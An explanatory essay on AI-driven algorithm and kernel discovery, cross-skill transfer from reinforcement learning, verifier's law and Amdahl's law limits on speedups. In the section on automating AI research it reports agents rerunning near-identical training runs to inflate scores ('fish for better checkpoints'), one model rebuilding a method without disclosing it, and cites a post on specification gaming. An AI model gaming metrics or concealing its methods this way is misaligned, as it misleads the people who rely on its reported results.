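With TTT-Discover, Yuksekgonul and colleagues did train the model, but only to solve one problem at a time. Such training can still have side effects. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on a single puzzle: fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The model worked inside a scaffold much like AlphaEvolve's, repeatedly editing a program that places the circles. With training, its runs reached an average total of 2.35 after 200 steps. Without training, they reached 2.10 after 600. (The best human answer is 2.634.)

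The researchers then gave a trained copy other open problems without training it further. Its average results were clearly better than the original model's and often matched those of copies trained on the new problems. Its best results were only slightly better than the original's.

On the inequality problem it trained on, the model learned more than how to format its edits for the scaffold. Wang and colleagues trained another copy with a reward for correctly formatted edits, whatever their effect. This copy averaged 1.678 on the problem, where lower scores are better. That was no better than the untrained model's 1.677, while training with the real reward gave 1.641. The check did not cover transfer to other problems.

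In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the general skill of improving a solution step by step. They ran an evolutionary search on 371 tasks with a large Qwen model and recorded about 156,000 of its edits. They then trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to imitate these edits, mainly those that had raised the score. On 22 tasks left out of the training, these models did 10.22% better on average than the same models without it. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 improved results on the held-out tasks by 14.1%. When one model was also trained to imitate unsuccessful edits, it did worse on three mathematics problems than the same model without this training.

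Lee and colleagues open by asking whether experience with GPU kernels would help a model make progress on a mathematical conjecture. They can't answer this from their experiment, because only four of the 371 tasks and 0.7% of the recorded edits involved kernels. The small models were also copying a much larger one, so some of their improvement may have come from imitating a better model rather than from practising optimisation.

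### Models trained to write kernels

Nobody appears to have published a test of a model's other skills, such as debugging or proofs, before and after kernel training. *TritonRL* (2025) and *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describe Qwen models trained to write kernels and evaluated on KernelBench. *LEAP* (2026) also gives results for general coding, but they come from a second model trained on general coding problems. These tests would not have shown a gain on other tasks, so they are not evidence that kernel training fails to help elsewhere.

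*MetaKernelBench* (2026) tests transfer between two kernel languages through written notes instead of training. An agent optimises a kernel in one language and writes down what it has learned. A fresh copy of the same model then works on the same problem in the other language, with the notes but without the first kernel. Across six models, the notes did not always help, and their effect depended on how good the first attempt was compared with what the model could do in the second language without them.

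### A specialist against general models

If kernel writing were a separate skill, a model trained for it should easily beat general ones. In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained such a specialist, with 235 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate more than 200,000 single steps from kernel searches, chosen because they produced correct or faster code. They then used reinforcement learning on steps where Gemini 3.0 Pro had made large improvements, rewarding the model for beating the kernel it was revising.

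Du and colleagues then put the specialist and several general models in the same scaffold, with 40 rounds of search for each KernelBench problem. These are the average speed-ups over PyTorch without its compiler:

| Model | Single operations | Short sequences | Whole networks | Average of the three | Kernels faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-Smith-235B-RL | 2.30 | 7.77 | 1.02 | 3.70 | 70% |
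| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2.30 | 6.89 | 1.14 | 3.44 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.14 | 5.83 | 2.02 | 3.33 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.46 | 4.78 | 1.26 | 2.83 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.86 | 3.96 | 0.76 | 2.20 | 62% |

The specialist has the highest overall average, mostly because of the short sequences. But on whole networks, which are the hardest problems, Claude's average is twice the specialist's. Claude wrote correct kernels for 99% of the problems and the specialist for 96%, and more of Claude's kernels beat PyTorch.

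The overall average is hard to interpret because it is an arithmetic mean that counts any kernel slower than PyTorch as zero. The specialist's 1.02 on whole networks doesn't mean that its kernels typically matched PyTorch. Only 46% were faster, and those must have averaged about 2.2 times PyTorch's speed. For Claude, 62% were faster, averaging about 3.3 times PyTorch's speed.

Specialised training evidently helped, since Qwen3-235B, a general model of the same size, averaged only 2.20. But Claude, which is also a general model, can match a specialist at kernels and beat it on the hardest ones. This doesn't prove that general ability produces kernel skill by itself, because Anthropic may have trained Claude on many kernel problems too. Developers may train a general model separately for each of the things it can do.

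### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Researchers have run before-and-after tests for mathematics and ordinary programming, which also have automatic checkers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, and trained both with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained a second copy of Qwen on these plus 5,000 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The table gives a selection of the scores, in per cent:

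| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after maths | Qwen, after maths and code | Gemma, before | Gemma, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
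| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

After the mathematics training, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Although both models trained on the same problems, often one improved on a test and the other got worse. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, gaining 2 to 4 points on three of the four mathematics tests and losing slightly on the other, so it had less to carry over.

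Qwen's jump from 11.8% to 53.6% on questions about a text is too large to attribute entirely to greater ability. The starting version of Qwen had not been trained as an assistant, and it may often have known the answer without giving it in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) documents such a case. A small Qwen model trained to find counterexamples went from 13% to 65% on a standard mathematics test that was not part of its training. The original score was so low largely because the model did not follow the answer template. Training it to imitate examples fixed that and raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then added only ten points.

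Most studies find that reinforcement learning harms other skills less than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports this for models of various sizes, though some models' gains in mathematics did not transfer to other fields. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports the same advantage for reinforcement learning, but finds only limited gains outside mathematics. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics after supervised fine-tuning.

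Some skills benefit more than others from training on other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model improved at mathematics whichever of four subjects it was trained on. Its logic and puzzle scores barely changed unless it was trained on logic or puzzles. How much transfer researchers find can therefore depend on which skill they measure.

### Why the effects go both ways

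Cheng and colleagues trace the mixed results to the strategies a model prefers. They had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times, both before and after its mathematics training, and grouped the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods. After training, all 16 answers used the same method, which compares neighbouring values found by binary search.

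They also built a simplified mathematical model of this process. Let *S* be the set of strategies that training favours for a new task, *M* the set of strategies that work on it, and $\pi_0$ the probabilities with which the model originally chose among strategies. After long training, the model picks a working strategy with probability

$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

Suppose a model tries every possibility 50% of the time, uses binary search 30% of the time and uses algebra 20% of the time. Suppose training then eliminates the first method and keeps the ratio between the other two the same. On a new task that only binary search can solve, the model's chance of picking the right method rises from 30% to 60% (0.3/0.5). On a task that requires trying every possibility, that chance falls from 50% to zero.

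In this simplified model, training only changes how often the language model uses strategies it already has. The results for the real Qwen were less clear-cut. About 13% of its answers after training used a method absent from all 16 earlier answers to the same question, although 16 samples can easily miss a rare method. The simplified model also implies that kernel training should help most with tasks where the habits of kernel work are useful, such as measuring before making changes, and could harm tasks that need something else.

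Losing variety matters for discovery, because a scaffold keeps the best of many attempts. Training on mathematics and code can help or hurt this kind of search, depending on the problem. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 32%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once from 63% to 60%. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt rate from 4% to 11% and the share solved at least once from 34% to 67%.

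### Longer tasks

Most of these experiments use short questions and small models. Research on agents has produced larger and more consistent gains. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model's reward was the share of hidden tests that its finished work passed, or zero if it broke an existing feature that the tests protected.

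The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On a set of hard command-line tasks, in a scaffold it had not trained with, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems, which takes hours, far longer than anything in the training. The model's success rate on these rose from one in 20 to five in 20.

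Mehta and colleagues argue that the trained model had learned to complete tasks more thoroughly. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it usually came close, with the typical failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. The trained model more often implemented every requirement and checked its work against the instructions rather than against its own code. However, these comparisons came from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so it was bound to look more careful. Every benchmark involved coding, and Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

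*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), from the same group, describes a Qwen model trained on 363 long office tasks, none of them in software engineering. Mehta and colleagues report that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. They attribute the rise to the model getting better at setting goals, keeping to them and checking results, but acknowledge that controlled comparisons are still needed to establish the cause. If they are right, kernel agents might gain something similar from hundreds of rounds of testing and revision, but that is still a guess.

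### A general factor in benchmark scores

Even if kernel training had no effect on other skills, models with high kernel scores could still be better at nearly everything. Psychologists call the tendency of different test scores to rise together a general factor. For AI models, a simple version is

$$x_{mb}\approx\mu_b+w_b\,g_m.$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is model *m*'s score on benchmark *b*, $\mu_b$ is the average score on that benchmark, $g_m$ is the model's general level, and $w_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that level. The differences between a model's actual and predicted scores are its individual profile of strengths and weaknesses.

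In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI looked for a common factor in models' benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. This first component accounts for about half the variation, and all its listed weights are positive. The list includes no kernel benchmark. The closest is GSO-Bench, which tests how well models can make existing software run faster. Its weight is 0.22, compared with 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions and 0.19 for the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Skill at optimising code therefore seems to correlate with other abilities about as much as skill at advanced mathematics does.

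Once the general factor is removed, just one other component stands out from the noise, and only barely. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was at the other end.

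Epoch AI separately compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. A model's rank in one field is therefore a good guide to its rank in another.

Part of the correlation between benchmarks reflects progress over time. Epoch AI points out that a 2025 model beats a 2022 model at almost everything, so comparing models released years apart makes benchmarks look more closely related than they are among current models. Filling in missing scores from similar models, as the component analysis does, probably has the same effect. Researchers also disagree about how many underlying factors explain the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds strong positive correlations among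 14 benchmarks across 39 models, but the *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found a single factor and one that found three.

A general factor also doesn't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, many different tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

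Epoch AI warns that specialist models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field, so a high kernel score from a model like Kernel-Smith is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from Claude. The ranking of models also depends on which kernel score is used. In Du and colleagues' results, DeepSeek's model beats Claude on the overall average but falls well behind it on whole networks.

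### One model, hundreds of problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By that count, the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of these open research problems. The release included the work on the matrix multiplication exponent described earlier.

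OpenAI also published new algorithms that day for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is used throughout science and engineering. The standard fast method needs about *n* log *n* operations for *n* measurements, and the new algorithms needed very slightly fewer. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the minimum is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ for methods that use only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Andreas Maier's article on the result notes that it has a proof checked in Lean. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would need less than a quarter as many operations if the constant factors were the same. The formula leaves out those factors, which determine whether a method is useful in practice.

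A model that OpenAI was preparing for general use had already produced similar results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presents solutions or new bounds for problems in fields as different as sphere packing, group theory, quantum computing and cryptography. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports further advances from Anthropic and Google. GPT-6 Astra is also one of the models that wrote kernels in Li and colleagues' tests of expert hints.

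Algorithm discovery can no longer plausibly be called an isolated skill. It was one for AlphaTensor, but the model behind the October release worked in many branches of mathematics, usually from one prompt.

These results all come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a proof is either right or wrong, so they show little about work that only people can judge. They also don't show how the model became good at so many kinds of problem. Practice in one field may have helped it in the others, or OpenAI may have trained it on all of them. In either case, a model that can find new algorithms is likely to be good at other mathematics too. It is still unknown whether more kernel training would make such a model better at mathematics or planning.

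## Why do these tasks improve sooner than others?

Kernels and multiplication methods have a clear test of success, as does the mathematics in OpenAI's October release. The usual explanation for their early progress is that a reliable checker that takes little compute to run can turn a model that rarely succeeds into a system that nearly always does.

### What a checker adds

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a kernel that beats the baseline, and its attempts are independent. If *p* is the chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

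$$1-(1-p)^k\approx 1-e^{-pk}.$$

If each kernel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being good, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one good kernel. On average, three will be good, and a checker that runs them all will find them. Without a checker, the developer has to pick one blindly, and its chance of being good is still one in a thousand, no matter how many others the model generated.

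Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either, because an answer that turns up three times in 3,000 will not win a vote. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that success can approach 100% with a perfect checker but stagnates with majority voting.

Even a perfect checker can't help if *p* is zero. DeepSeek-V3's 100 failures on each of 34 convolution problems, described earlier, may be such a case. An unreliable checker causes a different problem. If it wrongly passes a fraction *f* of the bad attempts, then a kernel picked at random from those that pass is good with probability

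$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

If the checker passes 1% of bad kernels, only 9% of the kernels that pass are good. Making more attempts doesn't raise this share, because the numbers of good and bad kernels that pass both grow in proportion to the number of attempts. To reach even 50%, the checker must pass no more than one in a thousand bad kernels.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a similar result for checkers that return a score. If the score correlates with true quality at ρ, the checker needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates to match a perfect checker with *N*. At a correlation of 0.7, it needs about 1.3 million candidates to match a perfect checker with 1,000. The paper also tested learned checkers, which are models trained to predict quality, on generated programs for which an exact test could measure true quality. A measure of the learned checkers' reliability fell from 0.94 to 0.32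 under heavy selection, while results with an exact checker kept improving.

Checkers help in training for much the same reason. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 94% chance that all of them fail and leave nothing to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes finding rare successes as the main difficulty once a checker has replaced human ratings.

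A graded score makes successes easier to find. Suppose a fast kernel needs three improvements, and the model finds each one in one attempt out of ten. Getting all three in the same attempt takes about 1,000 tries on average. If the timer shows a gain after each improvement, a scaffold can keep that version and look for the next improvement, so finding all three takes about 30 tries.

### Verifier's law

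The AI researcher Jason Wei named the idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions, which the table applies to the two tasks and, for contrast, to writing a machine-learning paper.

| Condition | GPU kernel | Multiplication method | Research paper |
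|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Same output in less time | Right product with fewer multiplications | Often not |
| Checking is fast | Seconds to minutes | Under a second | Days for a thorough review |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, with more chips | Yes | Only with more experts |
| The score tracks real quality | Well on tested sizes, less well on others | Exactly | Loosely |
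| The score is graded | Running time | Remaining error, then number of multiplications | A few coarse grades |

The entry "loosely" applies even to expert reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

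Some proposals are much easier to make than to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test. But preparation can make checking easier. Someone with an answer key can mark a hard mathematics problem instantly, and a good set of tests makes code quick to check.

Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a very clever form of guess-and-check. It can fit its solution to a single problem because nobody needs that solution to work on any other. A verified 4-by-4 multiplication method meets this condition because it works for all matrices of that size, but a kernel meets it only if users keep to the sizes that the search measured. In Gallego's study, 30% of the winning kernels lost their advantage on a setting outside the search.

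Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has already solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore contain few tasks that are hard to verify, so they can't show that AI does worse on such tasks.

Karpathy (2025) made a similar argument a few months later in *Verifiability*. He writes that the best guide to which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the work as exact rules, whereas now it is whether a model can practise the task. To practise, the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Otherwise, progress depends on imitating people or on skills carrying over from other training. Such carry-over is real but uneven, as the previous section described, so a task without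 a checker may still improve.

Kernels and multiplication methods also have short specifications. A few lines of PyTorch define what a kernel must compute and supply the correct answers for testing it. The table *T* likewise defines what a multiplication method must compute and is used to check it. A conference organiser, by contrast, may not know all the requirements until somebody objects to the plan. Models can also learn from decades of published multiplication methods and large amounts of open kernel code.

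Commercial value is less of a common factor. Faster kernels save money immediately, so companies have a reason to train models to write them, but the 48-multiplication method and the lower exponents don't save anyone money yet.

### Did progress speed up where checkers exist?

If checkers drive progress, then progress should have accelerated when developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for this acceleration in four measures: a general index of benchmark scores, METR's time horizon (how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics tests, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on the first three, but WeirdML showed no acceleration.

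This fits the explanation, since the first three measures draw mainly on mathematics and programming. However, none of the four concentrates on work that only people can judge, so the study can't show that such work improved more slowly. Besides being trained differently, reasoning models used more computing power for each answer than earlier models did, and they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

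WeirdML counts slightly against the simple explanation that tasks improve sooner because they are easy to check. It is easy to check, since an automatic test measures how accurately the model's program classifies data. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent training at WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow a model five attempts and no external tools. If that is right, an automatic checker isn't enough, and developers also have to train on similar tasks. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

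### Research without a checker

Kirgis and colleagues tested the other side of the explanation by giving agents work that no program can mark: the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that differs from its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running costs, separate funds for GPUs and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

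The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They also surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the study's 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

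A kernel agent that abandons a good idea too early can lose a few hours, but the scaffold can try the idea again in another run. Repeated attempts are impractical for research papers because each paper takes too long to review. An expert who spent two days on each review would need 24 working years to get through 3,000 papers, so even if one in a thousand were excellent, probably nobody would find it.

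The lack of a checker doesn't fully explain the failures. The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also ignored plain instructions, including a page limit that a program could check. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

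The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the team repeated one of the experiments in OpenAI's own coding scaffold. Newer models may do better, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on hard-to-score tasks too.

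### When a score was not enough

If some tasks improved sooner only because their results are easy to measure, agents should also do well at research that aims to improve a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of further training an existing language model. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

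On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But it slowed training, and after adjusting for that, the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved this gain by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The result refutes the claim that models can master any task with a score, but it is weaker evidence against Wei's full list of conditions, because testing a training method means training a model, which is slow and expensive. If each trial took 30 GPU-hours, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would cover 100 trials, and the chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand idea would be less than 10%. If each trial took one GPU-minute, as might be possible for a kernel, the same budget would cover 180,000 trials.

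The scores were noisy too. If someone runs a method ten times and reports only the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average, even if the method is useless. Both agents did something like this, repeating almost identical training runs even though they had recognised that it would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model).

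Slow and noisy measurement can't be the whole explanation, because two newer models that apparently knew about SDPO from their training data also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, much as the agents in the NeurIPS study had abandoned their early ideas. Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

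Fable 5 did much better when it could measure its progress quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one GPU. "SOTA" means "state of the art", and specification gaming is another term for reward hacking. The contest is more like kernel optimisation than like inventing SDPO, because each run takes seconds and the aim is to do a fixed job faster.

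### Training priorities and depth of ideas

Karpathy has since added to his own explanation. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a text that an AI model wrote from his talk and that he read before posting, offers a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The factors have no units, so nobody can calculate anything with them. But multiplying them implies that a model can still do badly at a checkable task if developers neglect the task or the training data contains few examples of it. In Karpathy's example, GPT-4 played chess better than its predecessor, possibly because OpenAI had included many more chess games in its training data, and not only because the model was generally more capable.

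The Alibaba kernel tests described earlier are further evidence of this. Two models had a checker from the start, but on three operations in the unfamiliar language FlyDSL, they beat the deployed kernels only after they received example kernels and better tools.

Developers direct much of their reinforcement learning at tasks they can check, so it is hard to tell whether these tasks improve sooner because they are checkable or because they get more training. A better test would be to build a checker for a neglected task, train a model with it, and compare the gain with the gain from equally intensive training on a task that people have to mark. Karpathy advises company founders to look for valuable, checkable tasks that the large laboratories have neglected. His advice makes sense only if having a checker means that training could work on a task, not that models are already good at it.

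Another rival explanation is that models succeed where progress needs many small improvements and fail where it needs a deep idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, also a LessWrong post, illustrates this with two results. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel used much the same strategy as the best human entries but executed it better. People developed Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights, in 2024 while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and it cut the training time by 21%.

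That competition times how long each entry takes to reach a clear target, so its checker scores deep and shallow contributions the same way. Kirgis and colleagues report that AI agents have since beaten a human baseline on the same kind of task, but through a large automated search over training settings. This suggests that a checker makes small improvements easy to find but doesn't necessarily lead to an idea like Muon.

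The explanation that these tasks improve sooner because they don't need deep ideas has held up less well in mathematics. Specialists had missed the untwisting lemma, the key to the lower matrix multiplication exponent, for decades, but an AI model found it without a score to guide it. People also tend to judge an idea's depth afterwards, and may call it shallow once a machine has found it.

### Making more tasks checkable

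Verifier's law would matter less if developers could build good checkers for most other work. Formal proof already provides such checkers for much of mathematics. Once someone has written a theorem and its proof in Lean, a program can check every step, however long the proof. But people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether the theorem is worth proving.

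For other subjects, developers increasingly use language models to mark answers. *CAPE* (2025) cites work by Su and colleagues, who found that different models usually agree on whether answers in medicine, chemistry, economics and education are correct, provided that an expert has written a reference answer. Even a small model with 7 billion parameters could do the marking. This lets developers train models on more subjects, but like Wei's answer key, it only works for questions that someone has already answered.

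Without a reference answer, a grader may need the same knowledge as the model it grades. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that this is true for recalling facts, but a model that struggles to solve a Sudoku can still check a finished grid. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. In the NeurIPS study, the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the program recognises good research or rejects everything.

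Heavy selection also exposes a checker's mistakes, as it did with the learned checkers in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. The paper nearly eliminated the gaming of these checkers in its experiments by continually correcting them against real outcomes while the model trained. The experiments used programs, for which an exact test could supply the outcomes at once, whereas the outcomes of a diet or a company's strategy would take years to arrive.

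People can also mark work against a detailed list of requirements. Epoch AI did this for jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They could do much of this work even though it is harder to score than a kernel. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

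## How much do faster kernels speed up AI development as a whole?

A faster kernel saves time only while that kernel is running. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster, but this cut the model's total training time by only 1%. For the same reason, AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much. There is now serious evidence that AI has sped up development at Anthropic, but nobody has traced more than a small part of that speedup to kernels.

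### Amdahl's law

Suppose one step takes a fraction *f* of a program's running time, and someone makes that step *s* times as fast. The other steps still take 1 − *f* of the original time, and the improved step now takes *f*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole program is therefore

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. However large *s* becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*). If a step takes up half of a program's running time, eliminating it only doubles the program's speed.

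The formula also works backwards. Google DeepMind gives the kernel's speed-up and the saving in training time, but not the share of training time that the kernel took. The saving is *f*(1 − 1/*s*), so

$$f=\frac{0.01}{1-1/1.23}\approx 0.053.$$

The kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved no more than that. This estimate is rough because the reported 1% saving in training time is a round number. A true saving of 0.5% to 1.5% would put the kernel's share at roughly 3% to 8%.

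Matrix multiplication as a whole usually takes far more than 5% of training time, but it is split among many kernels, and AlphaEvolve improved one of them. Further speedups to the same kernel would also save less time. After the first improvement, the kernel takes about 4.4% of the shortened training time, so speeding it up by another 23% would save only 0.8%.

As described earlier, the gain came from a better way of dividing the matrices into blocks, not from a new multiplication algorithm. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a chip works on 100 blocks at a time and a kernel divides the product into 110. The chip needs two rounds and is mostly idle in the second. If the kernel instead uses 100 blocks that are each 10% larger, the chip needs only one round, which takes 10% longer. The kernel then does the same arithmetic in 55% of the time.

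AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the effect on a whole model, but Amdahl's law suggests a limit. In the Qwen model described at the start, matrix-multiplication kernels took 72.7% of the time needed to read a prompt. If attention had taken all the remaining time, a 32.5% speed-up would have cut the total by 6.7%. Other steps share that remaining time, so the real saving would be smaller.

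A kernel can have a much larger effect if the step it replaces takes up most of the running time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, notes that the original, human-written FlashAttention apparently tripled the speed of some training set-ups. By Amdahl's law, the steps it improved must have taken at least two-thirds of the original running time. A leading AI company is unlikely to still have such a large and wasteful step in its training software.

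### What 1% is worth

Training a leading model costs so much that a 1% saving easily justifies the effort of optimising a kernel. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut this effort from weeks of experts' time to days of automated experiments. This frees the experts for other work, which may be worth more than the saved chip time.

AlphaEvolve's largest reported effect on Google's computing came from job scheduling, not from a kernel. It found a simple rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. By May 2025, Google had used the rule for over a year. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a matrix-multiplication circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much this saves.

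These gains are small compared with the normal pace of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having 1.2 times as much computing power, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. He guessed that together these improvements were equivalent to multiplying computing power by about four each year. At that pace, a 1% gain takes less than three days. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that his figure counts some gains twice, and puts improvements to the core learning algorithm at only about 30% a year. A 1% gain would still take only about two weeks at that rate.

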